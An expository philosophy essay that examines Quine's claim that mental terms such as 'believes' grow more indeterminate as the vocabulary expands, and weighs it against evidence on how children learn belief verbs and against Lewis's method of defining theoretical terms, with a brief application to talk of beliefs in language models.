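# Indeterminate meaning in mental vocabulary and the attribution of beliefs to AI systems

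## Quine's claim and the terms needed to state it

Mental terms are words for states of mind, such as "believes", "wants", "intends" and "is anxious". People apply them to one another every day, mostly without trouble, but philosophers disagree about what makes applying them correct. In *Science and Sensibilia*, the American philosopher W. V. Quine (1980) argued that these words are only loosely tied to anything observable, and that the problem gets worse as the vocabulary grows. The work consists of the four Immanuel Kant Lectures he gave at Stanford University in February 1980. Quine (1908–2000) taught at Harvard and was a physicalist, which meant he held that nothing happens in the world, including thinking, without some physical change.

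Quine makes the claim in three sentences of the first lecture. Mental terms are loosely tied to the physical world because people first learn them from things that others can observe, such as an anxious face or a threatening situation. Speakers then extend the terms to cases with no outward sign, based on felt similarity, and when they extend them too far, what others can observe no longer constrains their use. Quine then makes the point most relevant here: "Indeterminacy continues to mount with the proliferation of further mentalistic expressions." He means expressions that people learn only through their relations to earlier ones and that have no criteria of their own.

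A criterion, in this sense, is an observable circumstance that counts for or against applying a term, independently of other mental terms. A term without a criterion is a relation-only term. Quine gives no example in the passage, but "ambivalent" might be one. A child could learn the word by being told that an ambivalent person wants something and also wants to avoid it, without anyone pointing to an ambivalent face.

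Quine never published the lectures intact in English. An Italian translation by Michele Leonelli appeared in 1987, but Palgrave Macmillan published the English text only in 2019, as *Science and Sensibilia by W. V. Quine*, edited by Robert Sinclair. Quine did reuse parts of the lectures elsewhere. The philosopher Sander Verhaegh, in *Mental States are like Diseases*, traces the article "States of Mind" (1985) to the first lecture. In the article, Quine kept a comparison between mental states and diseases, both of which people recognise by their symptoms, and described how much a parent must grasp about a child's perceptions to teach the child to talk.

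*Pursuit of Truth* (Quine, 1992; first edition 1990), a late summary of his philosophy, is more favorable to mental vocabulary. Quine still holds that one person's belief is a condition of that person's nervous system, at least where beliefs do not "fade out into irreality altogether". He also observes that mental terms have long interacted with one another, and that this interaction has produced old and serviceable strategies for predicting and explaining what people do. The relations among mental terms that worried him in 1980 can therefore be a problem and still be a large part of what makes the vocabulary useful.

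One word of the 1980 text is in doubt, and it affects how severe the claim is. In a circulating copy of the typescript, Quine writes that we "do not have to depend" on behavioural criteria to support mental terms, but that the support is a matter of degree. Verhaegh quotes the sentence without the "not", which makes better sense of the "but". In Verhaegh's version, mental terms need behavioural criteria, though some need fewer than others.

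### The author of the *Iliad*

Quine's test case is the belief that the author of the *Iliad* was blind. He puts aside beliefs that are obscure because nobody can quite tell what the believer is supposed to believe, such as Transubstantiation, Predestination and the Trinity. Everybody understands "The author of the *Iliad* was blind", so any problem with the test case must lie in the notion of believing.

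A person might be ready to say "yes" whenever anyone asked whether the author of the *Iliad* was blind. Quine grants that this readiness is a physical state, "an elusive and enduring state of nerves", but denies that it is the belief, since lip service is neither necessary nor sufficient for believing. He doesn't give examples, but they are easy to supply. A student who privately suspects that the *Iliad* had a dozen sighted authors may still be ready to answer "yes" because the examiner expects it. A scholar may believe the poet was blind but lack the readiness to say so, because she plans to deny it to everyone who asks until her book on the subject is out. In *Pursuit of Truth* Quine even allows that a cat, which can't answer questions, can believe a mouse is in there.

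Conduct is another possible test. People who believe that their train is late will pace, look at the clock and peer along the track, as Quine notes in the later book. But Homer lived some twenty-seven centuries ago, and a belief about his eyesight calls for no such behavior. In the third lecture, Quine suggests using bets where we distrust what people profess, according to *Science and Sensibilia, by W. V. Quine*, Nunez's (2023) review of the English edition. But nobody knows how to settle a bet on Homer's eyesight, and people who never expect to collect have little reason to bet on what they believe.

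Quine finds it hard to imagine a neural difference that would separate the believers from everyone else. He offers no argument for this, and it is the part of the example that later discoveries could most easily overturn. The only remaining answer is that believers differ from non-believers in having the belief, which he dismisses as begging the question. He wonders whether the belief about the *Iliad* might be like "the vapors", a supposed disease that doctors once diagnosed but that had no single cause.

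For practical purposes, Quine proposes to study what people will assent to, as a tolerable substitute for what they believe. George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, doubts that Quine can use even assent. Assent has to be observable to serve as Quine's evidence, so it cannot mean inner agreement. Quine once suggested identifying it with the activity of certain muscle fibres, and George replies that people in conversation do not see one another's muscle fibres. This is a real difficulty for the substitute, because the student in the examination also says "yes", and discounting that answer as insincere requires appealing to what the student believes.

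The student example is not enough to support the sentence about mounting indeterminacy, because the example concerns a single belief and the sentence concerns whole terms that lack criteria. Quine chose an extreme case, a belief with almost no bearing on action. His own case of the late train shows that "believes" has good criteria in many of its uses. One could therefore agree that nothing settles whether the student holds this particular belief and still think the word has good criteria elsewhere.

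### Vagueness, underdetermination and indeterminacy

Quine does not define "indeterminacy" in the lecture, and three different things could pass under that name.

Vagueness is the mildest kind of indeterminate meaning. No sharp line divides mountains from hills, and no one can say exactly where a given mountain stops. Quine uses this example when he admits that "perception" is vague, and this does not trouble him, because the notion of a mountain is still useful. A vague word clearly applies to some things and clearly does not apply to others, and anyone who needs a sharper boundary can stipulate one.

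Underdetermination is a matter of evidence. *Pursuit of Truth* contains an example from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. Suppose that space is infinite and that solid bodies keep their size as they move about. Or suppose that space is a finite sphere, and that bodies shrink uniformly as they move away from its centre. All possible observations fit both accounts. Yet one of them may be the true one, for Quine is prepared to believe that reality outruns what human beings can find out. (He wavered, to be fair, over whether to call one such theory true or both.)

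When meaning is indeterminate, no hidden fact makes one interpretation correct. Nunez reports an example from the fourth Kant lecture, in which Peter talks about the class of all dogs and its members. Paul could take Peter's phrase to name the class of everything except dogs, provided that he treats Peter's other classes in the same way and takes "member of" to mean "not a member of". The two changes cancel out, so everything Peter says about dogs and classes still comes out true. On Quine's view, nothing about Peter makes either interpretation the correct one. For mental vocabulary, the counterpart of such an interpretation is a reading, which is a complete assignment of states to a set of mental terms that makes the accepted statements about them true. The terms are indeterminate when several readings fit all the facts.

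*The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* considers the choice between two incompatible accounts that fit all possible evidence. The choice is merely underdetermined if some fact makes one account true and the other false, and indeterminate if no fact does. The paper argues that Quine cannot both draw this distinction and reject, as he did, the division of truths into those that hold by meaning alone and those that depend on the world. This is a problem for Quine's system as a whole, but anyone who does not share his other commitments can still use the distinction.

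Of the three, Quine seems to have meant indeterminacy in the strict sense in 1980. Just before the *Iliad* example in the lecture, he leaves open whether holding a given belief is "a question of objective fact at all", which is a question about indeterminacy in that sense. He had also been using the word that way for twenty years in connection with translation. He does speak of the "vagueness" of mental terms in *Pursuit of Truth*, but if he meant only vagueness, his claim would be a modest one that adds mental terms to the list of words with unclear boundaries.

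### Translation, attitude and content

Quine's best-known thesis is the indeterminacy of translation. He imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting who agrees. But every occasion that supports "rabbit" supports "undetached part of a rabbit" equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one. This example concerns a single word, but the full thesis is about whole sentences. Two linguists could compile translation manuals that both fit everything the speakers do or are disposed to do, yet translate the same sentence into English sentences that are not interchangeable.

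The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* stresses that, for Quine, there is no fact about which translation is right, not merely a fact that is hard to find. According to George, Quine thinks this because he holds that saying what a foreigner's word refers to only reports that a certain pairing of words belongs to a manual that fits the behaviour. If two manuals fit equally well, there is no further fact for either to get wrong. Someone who thinks that reference is a hidden natural relation between words and things will take the same evidence to show only underdetermination. Quine concedes that no actual pair of languages illustrates the full thesis, since nobody is going to translate an unknown language from scratch twice. The case for it therefore rests on argument and artificial examples.

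Indeterminacy might enter a sentence such as "Ana believes that the bridge is safe" in two places. Attitude indeterminacy concerns the verb, that is, which state, if any, counts as believing, wanting or intending. Suppose Ana is the engineer who approved the bridge, and she drives over it every day but takes the long way round in high winds. Perhaps she believes that it is safe, or perhaps she hopes so and has decided to act accordingly. The meaning of "the bridge is safe" is not in doubt here. Content indeterminacy concerns the clause after "that". The man who said "Gavagai" surely believed something about what had just run past, but it is an open question whether his belief was about rabbits or about parts of rabbits.

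The argument of the first lecture bears directly on attitude indeterminacy. It concerns how people learn words like "anxiety" and how closely the use of such words stays tied to what can be observed, and Quine chose the *Iliad* example so that content would not be at issue. Content indeterminacy requires a further step, which *The intentionality of observation* (1973), a discussion of Quine's work, lays out. One way to learn what a person believes is to ask him, but to understand his answer we need a theory of what his words mean, and if translation is indeterminate, the evidence does not single out one such theory. Quine takes a shorter step in *Pursuit of Truth*, where he treats the clause after "that" as a sentence of the ascriber's own language, one that the ascriber would utter in the believer's place. Two ascribers with different translation manuals could then pick different sentences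 for the same believer. A philosopher who rejects the indeterminacy of translation can refuse to take this step, but would still have to answer the argument about attitudes.

### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the argument about attitudes runs as follows.

1. People first learn mental terms from circumstances that others can observe, and those circumstances tie the terms to the physical world.
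2. Speakers extend the terms to cases without outward signs, and the further they extend them, the less the observable circumstances control the use.
3. Speakers learn some further mental terms only through their relations to earlier ones, so that these terms have no criteria of their own.
4. Relations to earlier terms do not make up for missing criteria. They pass on whatever slack the earlier terms had, and they add more.
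5. No other fact, in the brain or elsewhere, settles what the criteria and the relations leave open.

Conclusion: several readings of the mental vocabulary fit all the facts, and the indeterminacy grows as relation-only terms join the vocabulary.

Quine states premises 1 to 3 and the part of the conclusion about growth. Premises 4 and 5 are additions, and the conclusion does not follow without them. An obvious objection to premise 4 is that each statement connecting a new word to old ones also adds a condition that a reading must satisfy, and more conditions could leave fewer readings.

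The argument needs premise 5 to get from underdetermination to indeterminacy, but only one of Quine's own comparisons supports that premise. People identified soluble things by watching them dissolve long before anyone understood the microscopic structure that makes sugar soluble, though the structure was there all along. If believing is like being soluble, a hidden state of the nerves may settle the cases that behaviour leaves open, whereas if it is like having the vapors, there is no such state. Quine thought that some mental terms would turn out to be like "soluble" and others like "the vapors".

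Even the full conclusion would not make talk of beliefs nonsense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, Quine held that words like "belief" do not merit a place in serious science, but he did not dismiss them as meaningless. In *Pursuit of Truth* he calls mental terms indispensable to the social sciences and everyday dealings.

People now apply the same words to machines. A language model is a computer program built on a neural network, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust, using enormous amounts of text, until the program is good at predicting what comes next in a passage. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, and many models can search the web, run code or send messages. Users say that a model "believes" the meeting is on Tuesday when it states this, repeats it when the question is reworded,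 and plans the week around it. They say that it "intends" to delete a file when it announces the deletion and starts on the steps. People say such things of one another on the same grounds, and the words help users guess what the program will do next. A model also has a fairly stable readiness to answer when asked whether the author of the *Iliad* was blind. That readiness is a physical state of a machine, just as the student's is a state of nerves, and if Quine is right, neither state amounts to the belief.

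## How people learn words for mental states

The first three premises of the argument are claims about how people learn words, so evidence about learners can count against them. In the 1980 lecture, Quine says philosophers may imagine how people could have arrived at their theory of the world, and leaves it to psychologists to find out how people actually did. His three stages of learning are an imagined account of this kind, and he collected no evidence about learners to test them. The stages fit words like "joy" and "anxiety" fairly well but fit "believes" badly.

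### Joy, anxiety and rain

According to Quine, a child learns what to call a feeling from other people, who judge what she feels from her face, her situation or what she says about it. He thinks nobody could learn mental terms without such outward signs to begin with. He takes this to be the point of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on private language, which deny that a person could give a word a meaning that nobody else could ever check.

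Children learn words for mental states on a less secure basis than words like "rain" and "rabbit". In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine has children enter language through "observation sentences" such as "It's raining", which all competent speakers present will agree on at once. He explicitly excludes reports of feelings. An adult and a child who both say "rain" are responding to the same weather, but when they both call the child's state "anxiety", the adult is responding to the child's face and the child is responding, at least in part, to a feeling.

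Yet even the lesson about rain involves a mental term. Verhaegh quotes an example from "States of Mind" in which Martha teaches Tom the sentence "It's raining". She encourages him if he says it when she can see that he notices the rain, and discourages him otherwise. To do this, she must be able to tell whether Tom perceives that it is raining, even if she never puts it in those words. Quine concludes that people rely on at least a tacit command of the idiom "x perceives that p" whenever they teach language.

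"Perceives that" takes the same kind of clause as "believes that", and Tom's behavior is excellent evidence of what he perceives, as when he looks up, holds out a hand, or runs indoors. So a mental term can take a that-clause and still stay close to what others can observe. Martha's skill may only be a knack for following Tom's attention, though, and she could have that knack without having any word for perceiving.

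At the second stage, the child applies "anxiety" without a teacher to later states because they feel similar to the earlier ones. Quine admits that felt similarity is itself a mental notion, but he thinks it is respectable because there is a test for it. An experimenter rewards an animal for responding to one stimulus, penalises the same response to another, and then presents a third. If the animal responds, the third stimulus is more similar, for that animal, to the first than to the second.

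This test works only for stimuli that an experimenter can present, which rules out private states such as anxiety. Quine therefore has to assume that people extend words to their private states in the same orderly way as they do to rabbits. He has some grounds for this, because people mostly agree when they extend words to new public cases, and he explains the agreement by their similar anatomy and shared training. But other speakers can keep checking a person's use of a word only in public cases. The assumption seems safe enough for pain and anxiety, but it is much less safe for believing, which has no obvious feel that a learner could recognise from one occasion to the next.

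### Skinner's account

The American behaviourist B. F. Skinner had worked on the same problem in *The Operational Analysis of Psychological Terms* (1945). Adults can reward a child for saying "toothache" at the right moments only if the pain comes with something they can observe. Skinner described four ways a community can overcome this problem.

Adults can sometimes teach a word for a private event by relying on a public event that regularly accompanies it. Skinner's example is a blind man who learns the names of objects by touch from a teacher who identifies them by sight. More commonly, adults rely on behaviour that the private event produces, as when a child with a toothache groans and holds his jaw. Some words describe the speaker's own behaviour, and adults teach them while they can see that behaviour. The speaker also feels his limbs moving, and can later rely on those sensations alone,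 as when he says what he is doing in the dark. Finally, people apply words for public things to private ones that share some property with them, as when they call a state of mind "agitated" or "ebullient". Skinner thought that words learned in these ways were too imprecise for a rigorous scientific vocabulary.

Verhaegh pairs Quine's felt similarity with the extension of words like "agitated" from things like stirred water to minds. The pairing seems loose, because Quine's child has the anxious feeling from the start, at first together with an anxious face and later without one. That is closer to the case of the man who can describe his movements in the dark. Quine and Skinner also disagreed about explanation. Skinner held that calling a man hungry does not explain why he stole a loaf, because the conditions that made him hungry would explain the theft directly. Quine looked to neurology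 for the full explanation and used behaviour to specify what needed explaining.

Skinner describes four ways a community teaches words for mental states, and all of them rely on something public. None corresponds to Quine's third stage, in which people learn new mental words from old ones. Quine gives that stage only one sentence, so evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

### How people identify belief verbs

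"Think" and "believe" look like good candidates for the third stage, since there is no typical facial expression for believing something. Children find these verbs hard. *Hard Words* (Gleitman, Cassidy and colleagues, 2005) reports that children start using mental verbs as such at about two and a half and do not fully tell them apart until about four. "Want" is easier. *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict* found that three-year-olds understand "want" as adults do, even when the reported desire conflicts with their own. At the same age, they have well-known trouble with "think" in reports of false beliefs.

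The speech that children hear and produce reveals little about what they have understood. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes early uses such as "I think it's a dog", in which "I think" may mean no more than "maybe". Similarly, an adult who is asked who stole the cupcake and answers "John thinks Bill was the thief" is mainly talking about Bill. De Marneffe and Elsner (2015), who give this example in *I think that's enough*, found that mental verbs rarely report beliefs in speech to children.

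A child could get the meaning of a word like "think" slightly wrong and not find out for some time. Van Elswyk, in *Veridicality and the acquisition of think*, proposes that children at first take "she thinks that it's raining" to be true only if it is raining. Most of the beliefs that people mention are true, so the mistake would seldom show until somebody reported a false one. This is a case of underdetermination, because two meanings fit what the child has heard so far and later evidence can rule one of them out.

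Lila Gleitman and her colleagues think that learners rely heavily on grammar to work out what a word means. In earlier experiments, adults tried to guess which verb a mother had said to her child. For hard words, they were right 17 percent of the time from a silent film of the scene alone, 15 percent from only the nouns in the mother's sentences, and 30 percent from both. They did much better when they also had the grammatical structure of the sentences.

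In *When we think about thinking*, Papafragou, Cassidy and Gleitman (2006) then compared scenes with grammar as clues to the meaning of belief verbs. Four-year-olds and adults watched filmed stories. At the end of each, a character described what had happened, using a nonsense word in place of the verb, and the viewers had to say what the word meant.

Each story had two versions. In one, a boy called Matt takes food to his grandmother, who is really a big cat in disguise, so he has a false belief. In the other, the cat goes along with Matt and the grandmother is real. The final sentence viewers heard was either "Matt gorps that his grandmother is under the covers!" or "Matt gorps a basket of food!" The experimenters used every combination of story and sentence.

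Gleitman and colleagues give the share of guesses that were belief verbs:

| What the viewers saw or heard | Four-year-olds | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| True-belief stories | 7% | 24% |
| False-belief stories | 27% | 46% |
| Sentences with a that-clause | 27% | 66% |
| A false-belief story and a that-clause together | 41% | 85% |

When the sentence was about a basket of food, hardly anyone guessed a belief verb. The that-clause was thus close to necessary, but it was far from sufficient for the four-year-olds, whose guesses also depended heavily on what they saw. If the two kinds of story were equally common, the figures imply that children who heard a that-clause after a true-belief story guessed a belief verb only about 13 percent of the time, compared with about 47 percent for adults.

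In a further experiment, the researchers replaced all the content words with nonsense, so that adult viewers heard sentences like "He glorps that the bleep glexes". The grammar was again a more reliable guide than the scenes, and the two together again worked best. Because adults and children respond to the same clues in roughly the same proportions, Gleitman and colleagues infer that young children mainly lack information rather than mental maturity.

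The nearest thing to a replication is a computer simulation by Barak, Fazly and Stevenson (2012), in *Modeling the Acquisition of Mental State Verbs*. They trained a statistical learning program on 15,000 artificial pairs of scenes and sentences, with 28 verbs distributed as in real speech to children, and repeated this a hundred times. They built the program to mostly treat the visible action as the topic of a sentence like "I think Mom went home" early in training, and to shift to the thinking as training went on. With that assumption, the program reproduced the difference between children and adults. But Barak and colleagues had labelled the thinking scenes in advance with features such as "consider" and "cogitate", so the simulation could show how verbs are matched to those features but not how a child picks out thinking in the first place.

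Quine claimed that people learn some mental terms only through their relations to earlier ones. These results support the weaker claim that learners rely heavily on language when they identify belief verbs. The linguistic help came from a grammatical construction, and "He glorps that the bleep glexes" contains no mental word besides "glorps". The stories also helped, which suggests that a person acting on a mistake is an observable circumstance that counts in favour of "believes", and is therefore a criterion as defined here. The experiments can't show how anybody learns a first belief verb, because the viewers already knew at least some and were guessing which familiar verb the nonsense word stood for.

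Hearing a verb with a that-clause doesn't settle its meaning, because "say" and "see" take that-clauses as well as "think". Finer grammatical differences narrow the choice. English allows "wonder whether she will come" but not "expect whether she will come", and "insist that she come" but not "suppose that she come". Learners still have to get the difference between "suppose" and "suspect" from something other than grammar, and relations to other mental words probably matter most there.

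Gleitman and colleagues also discuss "chase" and "flee", two verbs that apply to the same scenes. Whenever hounds chase a fox, the fox flees the hounds. Three-year-olds can still learn which verb is which by noticing who comes first in the sentence. Nobody thinks the meaning of "flee" is indeterminate because it shares all its observable circumstances with "chase", which is a reason for caution about inferring indeterminacy from missing criteria.

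### Whether the concept comes first

The psychologist Alan Leslie argues in *How to acquire a 'representational theory of mind'* that children do not get the concept of belief from words. Adults never explicitly teach the words for believing and wanting, yet children typically use them by about their third birthday, no later than they learn colour words, which parents very often teach.

Leslie's main argument is that a regress follows if children acquire the concept of belief by learning what a belief is. They would have to understand the explanation in terms of other concepts, and if they acquired those in the same way, they would need still others. If the chain ended in concepts of behaviour, children would be behaviourists, which Leslie thinks is plainly false; otherwise, the concepts would become more obscure at every step. The psychologist Josef Perner had proposed that children discover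 that beliefs are mental representations. Leslie replies that a child would then need the concepts of a representation, a proposition and semantic evaluation, and that acquiring any of these is no easier to explain than acquiring the concept of belief.

Leslie proposes that a mechanism in the mind connects the concept of belief directly to beliefs. He models this on colour vision. An infant can have a concept of red because her eyes and brain respond to red things, even if she has no theory of redness. Similarly, a child could have the concept of belief first and form opinions about beliefs later, without changing what the concept refers to. Leslie himself calls the extension to abstract concepts a wild idea.

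Some of his evidence comes from a test in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Ann moves it to a box. Children have to say where Sally will look for it. Most four-year-olds correctly say the basket, as do most children with Down's syndrome, but many children with autism get it wrong even when their IQ is normal. This pattern suggests that understanding false beliefs depends on something more specific than general intelligence. In other experiments, fifteen-month-old infants looked longer when someone searched for an object somewhere other than where she believed it was. Psychologists dispute what such looking times show, but Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, sees good reason to think that children have the concept of belief well before they pass tests like the one with Sally.

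However, some evidence suggests that language helps people learn to reason about false beliefs. Dungan and Saxe (2012) describe deaf adults in Nicaragua who failed false-belief tests when they had no signs for mental states, and passed after learning such signs. The 2025 review *Language and cognitive function in children* cites studies in which children who mastered that-clauses early also understood false beliefs early, even after allowing for vocabulary and general language ability. It adds that mastering the clauses may only be a sign that a child is ready. Dungan and Saxe also note that some patients with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can still reason about false beliefs. Perhaps people need language to acquire this ability or start using it, but can keep it without much language later.

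If Leslie is right, premise 3 does not apply to "believes", because the word would label a concept that children already have. It could still apply to "ambivalent" and other mental words learned later. Leslie's regress argument does little to weaken Quine's account, in which children start learning mental words from outward signs. The two disagree more seriously about what the mechanism is supposed to respond to. Red things reflect light in a particular way whether or not anyone has the concept of red. Leslie's account requires believing to be a similarly definite state, and Quine doubted that it always is. A child's mechanism may be excellent at detecting that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket and still have nothing to respond to in a person who is said to believe that Homer was blind.

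### Thoughts as a theory

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars tells a story in which mental terms begin as a theory. The members of a community can talk about public objects and about one another's speech, but have no words for inner episodes. One of them, Jones, notices that people often behave intelligently while saying nothing. He suggests that silent episodes rather like speech are going on inside them, and calls these episodes thoughts. He then teaches the theory to the others, who use it to explain what people do.

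At this point nobody reports a thought directly. A man called Dick infers what he is thinking from his own behaviour, just as he infers what other people are thinking from theirs. Jones then approves when Dick says "I am thinking that p" and Dick's behaviour supports this, and disapproves when it doesn't. Eventually Dick can say what he is thinking without checking his behaviour, and he is usually right.

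Sellars reverses Quine's order by putting the theory first and direct reports last. If this order is possible, a term that people learn from a theory can later gain a criterion. Once Dick's reports are reliable, other people can treat them as evidence. Sellars called the story a myth and did not offer it as history or child psychology, but it shows that how people first learn a word does not settle how closely the word will eventually be tied to observation.

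Philosophers also had a reason from their own field to give up defining mental terms one at a time. Stephen Stich explains it in the chapter *The Theory-Theory* (1983). Rudolf Carnap had suggested that John believes that snow is white if he is disposed to agree to "Snow is white". But John will agree only if he understands English, is paying attention and wants to let people know what he thinks. Adding these conditions improves the definition but also brings back the mental terms it was supposed to replace.

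Physics has the same difficulty. One might define two objects as equal in mass if they balance on a pair of scales, but a piece of iron and a piece of wood of equal mass will not balance in a strong magnetic field. The definition has to mention forces to exclude such cases, but equal forces cannot be defined without mentioning mass.

In *Operationalism and Ordinary Language*, Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor (1965) argued against followers of Wittgenstein who held that each mental term must have its own criterion. They pointed to the cloud chamber, where charged particles leave visible streaks. Physicists accept the streaks as evidence of particles because a theory explains how particles produce them. The streaks are not part of the meaning of "particle", and physicists did not first observe particles some other way and then find that streaks accompanied them. Chihara and Fodor suggested that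 children learning mental terms might similarly form many connected concepts and use the whole set to explain what people do. Behaviour would then be evidence for the set as a whole, and no single term would need its own criterion.

Chihara and Fodor challenge Quine more directly than Leslie does. They can accept that relation-only terms are common and deny that this is a defect, because theoretical terms in physics are like this too. Quine could not easily object to the comparison, since he made it himself in a 1980 comment on Sellars, which Verhaegh quotes. He wrote that we can tolerate mental predicates in the way that physicists tolerate "electron spin", which has no observational criterion either. The disagreement is then about premise 4 and how far a set of relations can fix what its terms mean.

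### Quine's remedy

Quine thought that throwing out every mental term without good criteria would be as unreasonable as demanding a separate measuring procedure for every term in physics. He considered observable criteria valuable, and the more a term has the better, but he advised weighing them against the term's potential to make a theory simpler or better at explaining things. A term that shows good promise in this way "can be excused its remoteness from perceptual criteria".

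Quine's sentence with the disputed "not" comes from the same discussion. Verhaegh's version omits the word, and Quine's other remarks favour that version. In the same paragraph Quine calls for a good measure of behaviourist discipline, and a month later he advised a group of psychologists not to freely use mental terms that behavioural criteria habitually fail to control. The "not" is barely possible, because Quine has just rejected the demand for full criteria. The remedy is the same with or without the word, because both versions make the support a matter of degree.

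Quine's comparisons with solubility, diseases and the vapors illustrate very different possibilities for mental terms. Solubility is the most favourable case, because putting a lump of something in water is an almost completely reliable test for it. Diseases are harder to identify. Doctors often misdiagnose them, even when they understand the biology, and rely heavily on what patients tell them. Quine thinks most mental states are like diseases in this respect. The vapors are the least favourable case, because the term did not refer to any single disease.

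Quine tests whether a mental state is real by asking whether a purely physiological description could pick it out, even if nobody could ever write that description. But he recognizes that this makes the test too easy. One could in principle give a physiological description of every stretch of every life in which somebody believed that the author of the *Iliad* was blind, and the enormous list would count as a description of the belief. Quine therefore requires the description to be reasonably short, though he gives no exact limit and admits that he treats the problem crudely.

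The remedy and the physiological test can lead to different conclusions about the same term. Quine accepts that some mental terms have no physiological equivalent of reasonable length, although each particular mental event is a physical event. Verhaegh gives "thinking about Vienna" as an example. The remedy would still keep such terms if they help people predict what others will do, even though no single kind of brain state corresponds to them. Having observable criteria doesn't guarantee that a term is worth keeping, since doctors could observe the symptoms of the vapors.

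## How far relations between words fix what the words mean

Premise 4 of the argument is that relations to other mental terms do not make up for missing criteria. Quine's own comparison with "electron spin" gives some reason to doubt this. Whether mental terms need criteria depends on how far relations between terms can fix their meanings. The British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey had the basic idea for working this out. David Lewis, an American philosopher and former student of Quine's, turned it into a general method of definition in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970).

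Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explains the method with a detective story. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. He adds that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X handed Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and much else. His listeners have never heard the three names before, and he never defines them, but they can follow the story. If it turns out to be true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they will conclude that X is Plum.

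Lewis treats everyday talk about the mind as a story of this kind, in which words like "belief" name whatever plays certain parts. He borrows Sellars's myth about Jones without supposing that anyone really introduced the words that way. He thinks it is a good myth if mental terms mean what they would have meant had it been true.

### Three clauses and three definitions

The full story would contain everything that people commonly know about how perceptions, states of mind and behaviour cause one another. Lewis at first thought one could simply collect these platitudes. By the time of *Reduction of Mind* (1994), he thought people knew them only in the way they know grammar. They can tell which explanations fit the principles, but they can't write the principles out. A toy theory with three clauses is enough to show how the method works:

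1. Perceiving that p tends to cause believing that p.
2. Wanting q and believing that A brings about q tend together to cause intending A.
3. Intending A tends to cause doing A.

Here p and q can be any states of affairs and A any action. For example, a woman who sees that it is raining comes to believe that it is raining. If she wants to stay dry and believes that opening her umbrella will keep her dry, she tends to form the intention to open it, and then she opens it.

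The words to define are "believing", "wanting" and "intending". The other words count as old, which for Lewis means only that people understood them before the theory existed. Counting "perceiving" as old is a simplification, because it is also a mental term. The simplification is fairly safe, since Martha could usually see what Tom perceived when she taught him to talk about rain.

The definitions take four steps:

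1. Write the theory as one long sentence that contains the three names: T[believing, wanting, intending].
2. Replace the names with variables, which gives the formula T[x, y, z]. Written out, it is: "Perceiving that p tends to cause x towards p; y towards q and x towards 'A brings about q' tend together to cause z towards A; and z towards A tends to cause doing A."
3. Add that there are such states: ∃x ∃y ∃z T[x, y, z]. This is the Ramsey sentence of the theory, which rewrites it without the new words.
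4. Define "believing" as a name for the first member of the one and only trio of states that satisfies T[x, y, z], "wanting" as a name for the second, and "intending" as a name for the third.

In symbols, believing is the x such that ∃y ∃z ∀u ∀v ∀w (T[u, v, w] ↔ (u = x & v = y & w = z)). The part from ∀u onward means that the trio x, y, z satisfies the theory T and no other trio does.

Lewis calls a trio that satisfies the formula a realization of the theory. Assigning its members to the three words gives a reading, in the sense used so far. Believing, wanting and intending all involve one another, but their definitions are not circular because they contain only old words and variables. Lewis also points out that every sentence in purely old vocabulary that follows from the original theory follows from its Ramsey sentence, so we can use either to predict what people do from what they perceive.

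The definitions add one requirement, that there be exactly one trio. The Ramsey sentence requires only at least one, but step 4 refers to "the" trio. Lewis thinks the detective already conveys this requirement by using "X", "Y" and "Z" as if each had a definite bearer.

If exactly one trio fills the roles, the method gives each word a definite meaning without giving each word its own criterion. It also leaves open what the states are made of. Suppose neuroscientists discovered that a certain pattern of neural activity, and nothing else, fills the first role in human beings. Lewis argues that they would then have to identify believing with that pattern. The identity would follow from the definition and the discovery, as "X is Plum" follows from the detective's story and the facts about Plum. So if uniqueness holds, the method is a serious challenge to premise 4.

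### Ties and near misses

A theory might have no realization. Chemists once introduced "phlogiston" for a substance that burning things release, but no substance does what they thought phlogiston did, so the word names nothing. It is harder to say what a theory's words name if it has several realizations. Rudolf Carnap's version of the method implied that they name the members of some realization or other, without settling which. In 1970 Lewis found that too arbitrary and held that the words of such a theory name nothing and that the theory is false.

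Lewis held that a word with several equally good candidates names nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. If the detective's story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard but also of Green, Peacock and Scarlet, then by this rule even "Y" names nobody, although Peacock is the only candidate for it. Lewis noted that on his account mental terms either all name something or all name nothing, so a tie between candidates for any one of them would mean that nobody has ever believed or wanted anything. That is a good reason to think the rule was wrong. Lewis suggested testing it by seeing whether people would call a theory false on learning that it had several realizations, and it is hard to imagine anyone giving up "believes" for that reason.

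Lewis was more lenient about near misses from the start. If the detective puts Y in the attic at 11:17 when Y was really there at 11:37, the story is strictly true of nobody, but the names still refer to the people who fit it closely enough, provided nobody else fits it equally well. For common-sense psychology, he proposed requiring only that most of the platitudes hold, which in the toy theory would mean any two of the three clauses.

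Tolerating mistakes in the theory never reduces the number of candidates and may increase it, because every trio that satisfies all three clauses also satisfies two of them, and other trios may satisfy only two. Assigning the words to the candidate that comes closest to satisfying the theory helps, but two candidates can be equally close.

Lewis also later softened his view of ties. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, considered a detective whose description of Jack the Ripper fits two people about equally well, and concluded that the name refers equally to both. In *Reduction of Mind* he said that he had changed his mind and now leaned towards ambiguity. Lewis (1997), in *Naming the Colours*, made the answer depend on how alike the realizations are. If they are very different, the words fail to refer. If they are much alike, the words refer indeterminately among them, and whatever is true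 on all of them is simply true. In between, it is indeterminate whether the words fail to refer or refer indeterminately.

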